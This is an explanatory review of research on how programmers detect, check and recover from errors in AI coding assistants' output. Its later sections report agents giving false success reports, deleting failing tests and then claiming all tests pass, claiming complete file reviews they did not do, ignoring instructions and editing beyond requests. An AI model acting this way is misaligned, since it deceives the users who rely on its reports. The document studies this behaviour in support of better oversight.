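# How programmers detect, work around and recover from errors made by AI coding assistants

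## AI coding assistants and how their failures are studied

AI coding assistants are tools that write, change or explain code when a programmer asks. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from vast collections of text and code and generate text one small piece at a time. Much of the code they produce works, but some is wrong, incomplete or solves a different problem than the programmer intended. The programmer has to notice these errors and decide what to do about them, though wrong code tends to look as tidy as correct code.

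### Three kinds of assistant

A completion tool suggests the next lines of code as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. The programmer still plans the program, fits the pieces together and runs the result. The first release of GitHub Copilot, in 2021, worked only this way. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a tool that offered short pieces of code around the cursor and could not run anything or coordinate edits across files.

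With a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT in a web browser, the programmer describes the problem, copies the code from the answer into the right file and runs it. If the code fails, the programmer pastes the error message into the chat. The assistant has only the information about the project that the programmer has supplied.

A coding agent edits files itself, runs commands and reports back. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes the core of an agent as a loop in which the model picks an action, such as reading a file or running a command, then receives the result before picking the next, until the task is complete. The programmer still has to define the task and judge the finished work, which may span many files. Agents seldom stop to ask questions while they work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar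 and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code, a widely used agent from Anthropic, paused for clarification in only about 3% of turns. A programmer who left something vague will therefore often discover a wrong guess by inspecting the result.

Product names don't reliably indicate these differences. Copilot began as a completion tool, later gained a chat window, and now also comes as an agent.

A few programming terms recur in the research. A prompt is the input a programmer gives the model, such as an instruction or a question. Context is the other material the model receives with the prompt, such as earlier messages and project files. A test is a short piece of code that runs other code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A diff is a line-by-line list of the differences between two versions of a file. Version control is software, usually Git, that keeps a project's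 history so that programmers can return to an earlier state. A commit is one saved step in that history. A repository is the project together with its history. The website GitHub hosts millions of repositories, many of them public.

### A bill that loses a cent

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that splits a bill into equal shares in whole cents, and gets this:

```
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
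    share = total_cents // people
    return [share] * people
```

The double slash divides and throws away the remainder. The programmer tests the function by splitting 900 cents among 3 people, and it passes with three shares of 300. On 1,000 cents, the function returns three shares of 333, which add up to 999, one cent short. Splitting 1,000 cents among 7 people gives seven shares of 142, or 994 cents, six short. The function is right only when the total divides evenly, and the one test happened to use such a total.

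The programmer might catch this by trying a total of 1,000 and adding up the shares. Someone who knows what the double slash does might spot it by reading the code. A test that adds up the shares for many different totals would expose it at once. Otherwise, people discover the error later, when somebody's accounts fail to balance, or never discover it.

What the programmer then writes to the assistant matters. "This is wrong" leaves the assistant to guess, and a plausible guess is to round up, which gives three shares of 334 and collects 1,002 cents. Asking for 334, 333 and 333 is better, though a special case for that one bill would satisfy the request. "The shares must add up to the total" is the rule the code broke. It covers every bill, and the programmer can turn it straight into a test. (It still doesn't settle who pays the extra cent.)

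Sending that message is only one of the possible responses, and they leave very different traces behind.

| Response | Where it leads | Trace in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again, with the rule | Probably a repaired function, which needs a fresh check on 900 as well as 1,000 cents | A message saying what was wrong |
| Looking elsewhere | A web page or colleague explains the usual remedy: hand out the leftover cents one at a time | None |
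| Editing by hand | A line or two of new code, and a programmer who now understands the function | None, unless the programmer mentions it |
| Undoing | The project returns to its last commit, with no lost cent and no function | A request to undo, or nothing |
| Giving up on the assistant | The programmer writes the function alone | The messages stop |
| Accepting the code unawares | The error goes into a commit and perhaps into use | The messages stop |

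The last row is a case of over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong answer. In the chat, over-reliance can look the same as giving up, and both can look like success.

### What each kind of evidence can and cannot capture

Researchers have four main kinds of evidence on how often programmers take each of these routes, but none covers the whole table. The general reason, according to Stol and Fitzgerald in *Guidelines for Conducting Software Engineering Research*, is that a study cannot simultaneously maximise how widely its findings hold across people, how precisely it controls what those people do, and how realistic its setting is. They add that critics should not fault a study for a weakness that comes with its method.

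Watching programmers work on a set task gives the closest view of how they handle an assistant's errors. In *Should I Give Up Now?*, Tie, Yao and colleagues (2024) studied 26 people, 21 students and five professional developers, as they built a web page with ChatGPT's help. The page had 13 parts, from a profile picture to a form that saves what visitors enter. Participants thought aloud, and they could search the web and stop whenever they liked. The researchers recorded their screens and interviewed them afterwards. This method can capture spoken reasoning, such as a programmer working out that 333 times three is 999, as well as web searches and hand edits that a chat log lacks.

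The drawback is that the group is small and the task is assigned. Tie and colleagues chose work that was unfamiliar to most of the students, and ten of the 25 students they recruited had never used a language model. Professionals told them that unfamiliar tools are routine in industry, which is a fair defence of the choice. But the participants would never have to maintain that web page, so they had less reason to track down a missing cent. Videos that programmers publish of themselves at work avoid the assigned task, but *Programming by Chat* points out that having an audience may also change behaviour.

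**Controlled experiments** test whether one thing causes another. *The Evolution of Empirical Methods in Software Engineering* (2019) defines them as studies in which researchers change one variable, assign people to the conditions at random, hold the rest constant and measure the effect. Researchers might give the faulty bill function to a hundred programmers and tell half of them that the assistant had already tested it. If clearly fewer people in that half found the lost cent, the reassurance would be the likely cause. Because the researchers planted the error, they would also know who missed it, which is very hard to learn any other way. Researchers can't assign some causes at random, such as ten years of experience, so comparisons of novices with experts are at best quasi-experiments, in which the groups may also differ in other ways.

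Experimental settings are artificial by design. *Empirical Formal Methods* (2022), a guide to a neighbouring field, mentions time limits and unrealistic programs, and concludes that laboratory results hardly apply to real cases. That seems too harsh, because an experiment can show that a cause has an effect even if the size of that effect in an ordinary working week is unknown.

**Session logs** capture real work, and in far larger quantities than laboratory studies can. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with 229,000 prompts and two million agent actions. They linked the sessions to commits to identify which lines the agent wrote and which the human wrote. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between programmer and agent. Of those sessions,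 5,785 come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and the rest from SpecStory, the export tool that also supplied the data for *Programming by Chat*. Because of these shared sources, agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than agreement among separate samples would be.

Chat logs miss whatever happens outside the chat. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counts a breakdown only if the programmer objects to it in writing, so it misses errors that programmers fix without comment or never notice. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this skews the data, because people complain when an agent ignores an instruction but often just fix a small bug themselves. The logs therefore overstate how often agents ignore instructions relative to how often they write faulty code. In 90.67% of the 16,118 breakdowns they found, the conversation also does not show whether anyone solved the problem.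 Linking sessions to commits, as Baumann and colleagues do, fills in some of what is missing by showing which lines were deleted, but not why.

SWE-chat also captures only some programmers and sessions. Its participants chose to install a logging tool, and a session never reached the public record if they threw away everything the agent wrote. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculated that the true average would be 65.9 if abandoned sessions missing from the data made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, and 51.2 if they made up 30%. The real share is unknown. *AgentLogs* (2026) avoids the opt-in by drawing on GitHub's own cloud agent platform, which displays every session on a public repository. Neither dataset includes private company code.

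**Surveys** let researchers reach the people who write that code and ask why they work as they do, but the answers are self-reports. Respondents misread questions or skip them, and Stol and Fitzgerald note that response rates below 30% are not unusual. *Empirical Formal Methods* adds that questions for a large audience have to be simple, which limits the depth of the answers. Memory and the wish to look competent also affect how people describe their own work, a problem that *Programming by Chat* raises about interviews. A programmer who says "I always check the code" may believe it, but may have tested the bill function only on 900 cents. Surveys also cannot count errors that respondents never found.

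### Why the date and the type of tool matter

Baltes and colleagues require any study that involves a language model to report the exact version of the model or tool and the date the researchers ran it. They warn that findings about one version may not carry over to the next, even within the same family of models. SWE-chat's figures show why the date matters. In its April 2026 release, 44.3% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits, compared with 59.4% in the September release. Better agents may account for part of the rise, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%.

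*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that breakdowns became rarer per message between February 2025 and April 2026. Faulty code made up a shrinking share of these breakdowns, while ignored instructions and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share.

Findings about how programmers handle errors may stay accurate for longer than measured error rates. The models Tie and colleagues had tested, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were out of date by the time they were revising their paper, so they repeated the task with six professionals using GPT-5.1. The newer model was better at producing some pieces of code in one attempt, but the same categories of failure and the same remedies appeared. Although the sample was small, this is some reason to trust an older study's description of behaviour more than its percentages.

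The type of tool matters at least as much as the date. Tang and colleagues found faulty code in 22.89% of the breakdowns in code editor sessions and 8.49% of those in command-line sessions, where programmers tend to hand over larger tasks. Ignored instructions appeared in 32.26% of the editor breakdowns and 49.49% of the command-line ones. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the way programmers worked in each setting may not explain these differences. The meaning of "reject" also varies by tool. With a completion tool it means typing on, and with a chat assistant it means leaving the suggested code in the chat. With an agent it can mean undoing edits in a dozen files after a command has already run, so a rejection rate for completions is a poor guide to how often programmers turn down an agent's work.

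## What counts as an error in an assistant's answer

The bill function is clearly wrong because it loses a cent. Other versions could fail in less clear-cut ways. One might hand out every cent but return the shares as decimal amounts, although the programmer asked for whole cents. Another might give all the spare cents to the first person when the programmer wanted them spread around but never said so. A third might do exactly what the programmer wanted and still be useless to a beginner who can't work out which file it belongs in.

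An assistant's answer can fail because the code doesn't work, breaks a stated instruction, misses what the programmer meant, or doesn't help that particular programmer finish the task. Researchers who count errors usually check for only one or two of these failures, so two teams can disagree about whether the same answer failed.

### Code that does not work

Researchers who study bugs mostly examine whether the code works. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and sorted the bugs they report by type. Functional bugs produce wrong output or the wrong feature. Stability bugs include crashes and slowness, syntax bugs stop the program from running, and system bugs involve things like memory, files and databases. Bugs in test code have their own category, and the last category is for bugs that the studies describe too vaguely to classify.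 Functional and stability bugs come up most often.

Even this standard is imprecise. Gao and colleagues count hard-to-read code as a stability bug, even if it does everything it should. They also count code that runs but doesn't do what the user intended as a logic bug, so the same category covers code that doesn't work and code that works but isn't what the user meant. This matters little for ready-made problem sets such as HumanEval, a collection of short Python exercises, because the only intention to meet is the one stated in the exercise. It matters more in ordinary projects, where nobody has written down the intention so completely.

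Passing tests doesn't establish that code is correct, because the tests may not cover every case that matters. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gives an example from CronTab, a scheduling library. An agent made the library work under Python 3 and passed the tests for that task and the next one. When it later had to make the library accept Sunday as the end of a range of days, eight of ten tests failed because its original repair had fixed only what the earlier tests checked. The agent completed the same task when it started from the human developers' repair, which had also passed the earlier tests.

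### Working code that nobody asked for

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) treats changing files that the programmer never mentioned as a violation, even if the code works and passes its tests. In one case, an agent correctly filled in a function's missing logic, then rewrote the existing explanatory text. In another, an agent asked to complete one function in one file also created a new test file and ran it.

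Many programmers would welcome an extra test file. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measured unneeded edits by 18 models and found that, on a standard set of repair tasks, 61% of these edits were to test files. The extra tests caught 68.1% of the bugs that the researchers planted, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. On a second set of tasks, where agents built new features, 58% of the extra edits were to code. The benefit of these edits is less clear, because somebody has to read and maintain the code.

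If an assistant adds extra files and the instruction didn't rule them out, whether this is an error depends on what the programmer wanted, not on whether the code works. Often the only evidence of that is how the programmer reacts.

An assistant can also make an error by following an instruction. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for agents, often called AGENTS.md, which can go out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), OpenAI's agent Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match an outdated file in 20 of 80 runs. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. The agent had broken working code, which is almost certainly not what the projects' owners wanted. Claude Code never rewrote existing code. After the researchers added one sentence that made the agents follow the code, Codex CLI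 stopped rewriting it, and both agents reported the conflicts in every run.

### Answers that do not help the person finish

Tie and colleagues judged ChatGPT's answers by whether the participant got any further with the web page. They split each session into exchanges of one prompt and one answer, then checked the recordings to see what the participant did with the code. They rated an answer helpful if the participant left its code in the project, partially helpful if the participant kept only some of the code or had to work on it further, and unhelpful if the participant removed everything or started again. They counted both partially helpful and unhelpful answers as failures. In the sessions with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 92 answers (58%) were failures.

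A correct answer can fail by this rule. One participant asked how to change the size of some text, and ChatGPT suggested an nth-child selector, an advanced way of picking out elements by their position on the page. The selector is valid, but a simple style rule would have been enough. ChatGPT didn't explain why it chose the harder technique, and the participant was left unsure whether it was the best approach.

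The rule can also count a faulty answer as helpful. If a participant had kept the bill function without noticing the lost cent, the answer would have been rated helpful, and replacing the code later would not have changed the rating. Tie and colleagues scored the finished pages separately, with three points for each of the 13 parts, so a participant could still lose marks for a fault that remained at the end.

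They found nine types of failure. One answer could fail in several ways, so the counts add up to more than the number of failed answers.

| Type of failure | What went wrong | GPT-4 and GPT-4o (150 labels) | GPT-5.1 (58 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answer | Parts of a large request were missing | 36 | 10 |
| Lacks context | The answer lost the thread of the conversation | 24 | 7 |
| Overwhelming answer | A very long reply had no clear steps | 21 | 5 |
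| Missing preconditions | The answer skipped a set-up step | 19 | 6 |
| Overcomplicated answer | The solution was harder than the task needed | 19 | 1 |
| Unresponsive to prompt changes | The participant changed the request and got the same output | 16 | 15 |
| Irrelevant answer | ChatGPT misunderstood the question | 7 | 10 |
| Erroneous answer | The code or explanation contained a mistake | 5 | 2 |
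| Incorrect image | A requested picture did not show the right thing | 3 | 2 |

Some of the paper's percentages don't match its counts, and the counts are a better guide. The paper lists the 24 answers that lacked context as 17% and the 16 unresponsive answers as 9%, but out of 92 failures they are 26% and 17%.

Only five of the 92 failures are labelled "erroneous". Counting only bugs in the code would have missed most of what held these people up. The distinction between bugs and other failures isn't perfectly sharp, since a missing set-up step also stops a program from running. One student hit an error while putting the page online and needed several more prompts to discover that ChatGPT had left out a package to install.

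### Whose fault a failed answer is

Tie and colleagues traced the failures to five causes on the user's side and seven on ChatGPT's. They assigned a failure to the user when a vague instruction, a missing requirement or a stray edit came directly before it, and to ChatGPT when the prompt contained enough information but the answer was still wrong or incomplete. Many failures had causes on both sides.

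Vague prompts were the most common user-side cause in the original sessions, with 22 cases. One student asked only how to create a web page in HTML and received a long, general answer. In 14 cases the participant asked for too much at once, and in 11 the participant lacked the words to describe the problem. Two participants used "block" for a section of the page, and ChatGPT interpreted it differently. Skimming accounted for five cases and accidental changes for two. One participant broke the page by renaming a file that the rest of the code relied on.

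The most common cause of failure on ChatGPT's side was not showing where in the existing code a change belonged (21 cases). ChatGPT lost track of the conversation in 18 cases, and it gave poor guidance on handling files and ignored instructions in 16 cases each. It sometimes switched between the names "style.css" and "styles.css" in one conversation, which is enough to break the link between a page and its styling. Fifteen answers were at the wrong level for the participant, nine contained code that ChatGPT had not checked, and four failures occurred because it could not show what a page would look like.

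User-side causes make up 54 of these 153 labels, or a little over a third. Tie and colleagues wanted to see ordinary use, so they gave participants no training in writing prompts. A more practised group would probably have caused fewer failures. The researchers present the causes as interpretations because they did not vary participants' prompting skill in an experiment.

In the six sessions with GPT-5.1, the user's share of the causes hardly changed, at 16 of 45 labels, but the types of failure did. Overcomplicated answers almost disappeared. Answers that ignored a changed prompt rose from about a tenth of the labels to a quarter, and irrelevant answers also took a larger share. Participants could get close to the finished page with a screenshot and very little prompting, but when they asked for a small adjustment, GPT-5.1 tried to regenerate all the code or reported a change it had not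 made. One participant said, "The more I try to fix this, the worse it gets."

This shift makes sense if users mostly ask for corrections after a better first answer. It is still weak evidence about the model. All six participants were professionals with more than five years' experience, while most of the original group were students, so GPT-5.1 wasn't tested with beginners, who might have found its answers more confusing. With so few people, one or two conversations in which the model repeatedly ignored prompts could also account for much of the rise in ignored prompts.

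### Breakdowns that programmers complain about

Tang and colleagues compared what agents did with what developers told them to do and what developers wanted. Their evidence was pushback, meaning messages that correct or reject an answer or report that it failed.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read each of the 20,574 sessions as a whole and listed possible breakdowns, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it removed every entry that the quotations did not support, which cut the list from 29,896 to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining entries and judged 93% of them genuine. For 30 sessions, reviewers also rated how completely the method had captured the breakdowns that the conversation supported, and the average rating was 1.77 out of 2.

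The breakdowns take seven main forms, and about 30% of them have more than one.

| Form of breakdown | Example | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | Keeps asking for confirmation after the developer told it not to | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | Builds endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate report on its own work | Confirms that a feature is complete, and the feature fails on the next use | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
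| Faulty code | Adds a test that expects the wrong year | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Insists that the files causing an error are not in the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | Changes the layout of slides when the developer only asked why one looked different | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Badly formed command | Uses a command separator that the developer's system does not accept | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

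Faulty code ranks only fourth among programmers' complaints. They complain more than twice as often about ignored instructions, but the difference in how often the two problems occur is smaller than this suggests, because programmers fix some small bugs without mentioning them.

The causes are less informative than the forms. The most common, at 36.49% of cases, is "instruction-following failure", which means the agent didn't follow a clear instruction and there is no explanation in the log. This label covers nearly three quarters of the broken constraints, but it only restates that the agent ignored an instruction. In another 26.85% of cases, no cause can be identified from the log, and for faulty code that share is about half.

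The other breakdowns, roughly four in ten, had a more specific cause. The developer's request was unclear in 15.36%, the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project in 11.11%, and it knowingly did more than the developer asked in 9.47%. Lost context (4.30%) and habits that overrode a stated preference (2.44%) were rarer. Even these labels are somewhat uncertain, because the two human annotators chose the same cause only 65% of the time.

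Tang and colleagues found about 13 breakdowns per 100 developer messages in editor sessions, compared with five in command-line sessions. Unclear requests caused a larger share of breakdowns in editors (17.65% against 11.15%), while failure to follow instructions caused a larger share on the command line (48.50% against 29.96%). Most of the command-line data came from a different source, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only SpecStory data. The differences were smaller but in the same direction. For instance, failure to follow instructions appeared in 44.75% of SpecStory's command-line breakdowns.

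The overall rate of breakdowns fell by about 0.8 per 100 messages each month. Some of that fall may come from the growing number of command-line sessions, which have fewer breakdowns per message. The growing share of broken constraints is better supported, because it is statistically significant in editor and command-line sessions separately. Inaccurate reports also gained share, but the increase is significant only when the two kinds of session are combined. The changing mix of sessions may explain part of that increase, since inaccurate reports are more common on the command line. Neither problem necessarily became more frequent, because the total number of breakdowns per message was falling.

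### False success reports

A false success report is an assistant's statement that work is done or tested when it is not. Tang and colleagues use a slightly wider category, inaccurate reports, which covers any false account of the current state of the agent's work, including claims about actions it never took. A prediction that turns out wrong doesn't count. In more than a quarter of the inaccurate reports, the agent claimed to have met a constraint that it had broken.

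A false report is an error in the agent's account of its work, so it can accompany any kind of failure. It can also occur when the code is correct, as when an agent claims to have run tests that it never ran.

Most false reports overstate the success of work the agent actually did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) analysed 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged an agent's report and the agent had then admitted the problem. They found that 69.3% of the claims overstated success. In one case, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the change the user was waiting for had not arrived. In another, an agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

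Among the remaining claims, some misstate a number or the result of a check (13.3%), others credit real work to the wrong place or version (8.3%), and others present a guess about a cause, or a mistaken technical rule, as fact (12.4%). Yang and colleagues call all of these unfaithful reports, but not all of them are false success reports. For example, one agent did create four to-do files, but it gave the total as 14 when there were ten.

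Yang and colleagues count an optimistic report as false only if there is evidence against the claim or the claim goes beyond what the agent's records establish. A missing test is not enough by itself. They counted a case in which an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung immediately. The word "should" expressed some doubt, but the agent had then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging.

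Tests are poor protection if the agent can change them. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an example of an agent that deletes two failing tests and later reports that all tests pass. The report is accurate about the remaining tests, but a programmer who reads it will believe something false about the project.

An agent that doesn't mention a gap in its work can give a reader the same wrong idea as one that falsely reports success. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and used the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. Even by a lenient standard, in which a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs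 the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

Smyth and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on whether the review reached the right conclusion, because an agent can skip a file and still find everything that matters. However, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The tasks were all reviews of many files, so these rates don't carry over to everyday coding.

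An agent's admission of failure seems to deserve more trust than its claim of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the coding agents' final reports with the record of what they had done. Nine reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted it.

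### Errors that nobody objects to

Identifying errors by programmers' objections also misses those that surface late. A programmer who tried the bill function only on 900 cents sees nothing wrong with it. If the accounts fail to balance a month later, the complaint will appear in a different session or outside the data researchers collect.

Tang and colleagues applied the pushback rule strictly. They discarded about 5,300 candidates, 39% of those removed in the second pass, because the model had flagged something the agent did but the developer had not objected. Many of these flags probably concerned matters of taste, but the rule would also have removed any real error that the developer overlooked.

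The errors that programmers miss are unlikely to be a random sample. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers found syntax errors the easiest to deal with, and misunderstandings and forgotten special cases hard to diagnose. Programmers complain about a crash within seconds but may never complain about code that loses a cent, so pushback gives a fuller picture of obvious errors than of subtle ones.

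The size of the gap is hard to measure. Besides studying the admitted cases, Yang and colleagues checked one work report from each of 435 randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions against the agent's records, whether or not the user had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). Tang and colleagues' figures imply about 3,640 inaccurate reports in 20,574 sessions, so user pushback revealed one in at most 18% of sessions, even though a session can contain many reports. Although the samples differ and Yang and colleagues also counted small slips that a user might notice but not mention, the difference is large enough to suggest that many false claims go unchallenged.

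The same gap makes the falling rate of breakdowns ambiguous. Developers may be complaining less because agents make fewer mistakes, or because they read less of what the agents write. The contrast between editors and the command line is ambiguous too, because a developer who hands over a large task from the command line sees less of the code along the way and will notice an ignored instruction more easily than a bug. Developers may also reject an answer that was right. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and see how programmers check them.

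## Checking the answer: running, reading and testing generated code

A programmer who receives the bill function can run it, read it, test it, look up the double slash in the Python documentation, show it to a colleague or ask an AI to check it. Any of these checks can expose the lost cent or miss it.

### The checks programmers report

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from an academic survey led from the University of Michigan. The respondents were scientists who write code for their research, nearly all of them in the United States. In July and August 2025, each described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. The shares below are of the 506 accounts that were specific enough to classify, and one account can mention several checks. The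 other two columns give the typical strengths and weaknesses of each check.

| Check | Share of accounts | Good at exposing | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | Crashes, missing packages | Wrong results on inputs nobody tried |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% | Missing or impossible values | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Reading the code | 19.4% | Shortcuts, unwanted steps | Quirks of unfamiliar functions |
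| Inspecting a plot | 16.2% | Wrong layout, odd trends | A neat plot of the wrong data |
| Domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% | Results that contradict known facts | Errors that fit expectations |
| Consulting documentation | 8.9% | Options that don't exist | A real function used for the wrong purpose |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% | A wrong method | Cases unlike the known one |
| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% | Steps the programmer didn't want | Errors that the explanation repeats |
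| Running a test suite | 2.8% | Any broken rule that a test covers | Rules without a test |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% | Misunderstood needs | Small slips in long code |
| Checking the maths by hand | 1.2% | Wrong formulas | Cases too large to work out |
| Comparing with another AI | 0.4% | Errors only one model makes | Errors both models make |

The figure for running code is probably too low. The researchers counted only what respondents wrote, so if a scientist mentioned only looking at a plot, they counted that as inspecting a plot and not as running code, even though the code must have run to produce the plot. The figure for test suites may also be too low, because "I tested it" counted as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a set of automated tests. Still, 28.7% of the same people said they regularly use unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time,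 so many of them apparently didn't use such tests on the task they described, or didn't think them worth mentioning.

The choice of check depended on the task. Of 100 people who had asked for help with a plot, 56 inspected the plot, and one said of such code, "I probably accept it immediately." Of 88 who had asked for help with a bug, 31 only ran the code, usually to see whether the error message had gone. Of 59 who had asked for mathematical or scientific computing, only seven did no more than run the code, while others compared the output with textbook examples or with values they had worked out by hand. The difference makes some sense, because programmers can see whether an error message has gone but often can't see that an integral is wrong. However, an error message can also disappear because the repair skips the step that caused it.

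Respondents also rated, from one to five, how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the output. After accounting for programming experience, the researchers found no reliable connection between these ratings and the checks people reported. The ratings were also unrelated to the number of checks (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Confidence in evaluating the output rose with confidence in the tool (0.33) and with confidence in doing the task alone (0.30). A programmer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to how they checked the code. That confidence may still have been justified, but nobody examined whether the code in these accounts was right.

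These are scientists, most of whom used ChatGPT in conversation. Professional software teams are more likely to already have tests and reviews.

### Running the code

Running code is quick, and it reliably exposes anything that stops the program. To expose a wrong result, the programmer needs an input on which the code fails and some idea of the right answer. Scientists often don't know what the answer should be, because they write the program to find out. Some of O'Brien and colleagues' respondents dealt with this by testing the code on a smaller problem. One built two tiny data files whose correct result was obvious, and another used a small dataset with a known regression result. The bill function can be tested the same way, by splitting ten cents among three people.

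Examples from the request make poor test inputs, because the assistant was given them too. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people from a university community three Java projects containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot. One project had to find the path through a grid of numbers with the smallest sum. Part of Copilot's solution was a series of "if" statements that returned the answers to the sample problems. Such code is correct on every sample but has no method for solving other problems. Participants who read it were baffled at first, and one looked for a special meaning in the numbers before realising where they came from.

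The same participants ran their code about 7.5 times per task, often after adding lines that printed intermediate values. They used a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so that the programmer can inspect it step by step, about 2.4 times per task.

### Reading the code or the diff

Reading code can expose an error that no input has triggered yet. In another of the three projects, a zoo management system, Copilot's code for creating a lion set the colour of its feathers. The code looked tidy, but anyone who knew that lions have no feathers could spot the error by reading it.

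Tang and colleagues recorded where participants looked and what they did in the code editor. Participants often switched between the code and the comments beside it, which were the prompts that had produced the code, so they were probably comparing the request with the result. Many read all the code first to understand its purpose, while others followed it step by step in their heads. Several expected Copilot to get the syntax right and the logic wrong, and concentrated on the logic.

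The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. That group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group, where 11 of 14 people never realised that the code came from an AI. The informed participants also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a heavier mental workload. With 14 people in each group, the difference in bugs fixed is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Participants had to both find and fix a bug within the 20 minutes allowed for each project, so the rates don't show how many bugs they overlooked.

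A newer experiment casts some doubt on whether a warning makes people read more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, varying the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without. Participants spent longer looking at labelled code. The difference was negligible for very short passages, but it was about five seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line passage.

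Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements suggested otherwise. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps between points as a sign of detailed, line-by-line reading, and the jumps were about as long with the label as without it. Jump length is an indirect measure, though, and somebody who looks at the same lines for longer may well be thinking harder about them. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so the experiment can't settle whether the extra seconds were useful. It also differs from the Copilot study, where the informed group knew the true origin of the code and could run it.

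Expectations affected what people looked for. Twelve of the 32 participants changed their criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for style and consistency problems, while those who trusted it less focused on logic. A trusting reviewer could therefore spend longer on a passage and still miss a logical error.

Fourteen participants used the prompt, which the label displayed above the code. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven treated it as an explanation of what the code did, and two did both. Only checking the code against the prompt is likely to expose working code that solves the wrong problem, and only if the prompt contains the relevant requirement. If the prompt doesn't say that the shares must add up to the total, the bill function matches it even when they don't.

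A diff lets reviewers read only the lines that changed, which helps in a large project. But they can miss lines that an agent should have changed and didn't, unless they know to look for them.

### How errors get past two checks

Some invented numbers show how checks work together. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers are wrong. Running the code catches 60% of those, or 12, and leaves eight. Reading catches half of the remaining eight and leaves four. As a calculation:

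0.20 × (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.04

Of every 100 answers, 4 are wrong and go unnoticed. If the programmer discards the 16 that failed a check and keeps the other 84 in the project, about one in 21 of those kept is wrong.

The calculation assumes that reading catches half of *the errors that running missed*, which is harder than catching half of all errors. Suppose reading alone would catch ten of the 20 wrong answers. If all ten are among the 12 that running catches, reading adds nothing and eight errors get through. If the ten include all eight that running missed, none get through. Four get through if reading is equally likely to catch an error whether or not running caught it.

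Running code and reading it probably catch, and miss, many of the same errors. A missing bracket stops the program and is also easy to see. A misread requirement can pass both checks because the resulting code runs without errors and reads well.

### Tests that repeat the mistake

Tests have an advantage over running and reading the code because they stay in the project, and the programmer can rerun them after every change. In the invented example, tests that caught half of the four remaining errors would leave two.

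But the programmer may ask the assistant to write those tests too. An assistant working from the faulty bill function could easily write a test that splits 1,000 cents among three people and expects 333, 333 and 333, which the function would pass. If all four remaining errors are of this kind, the tests catch none of them and may even do harm, because a programmer who sees every test pass has less reason to keep looking.

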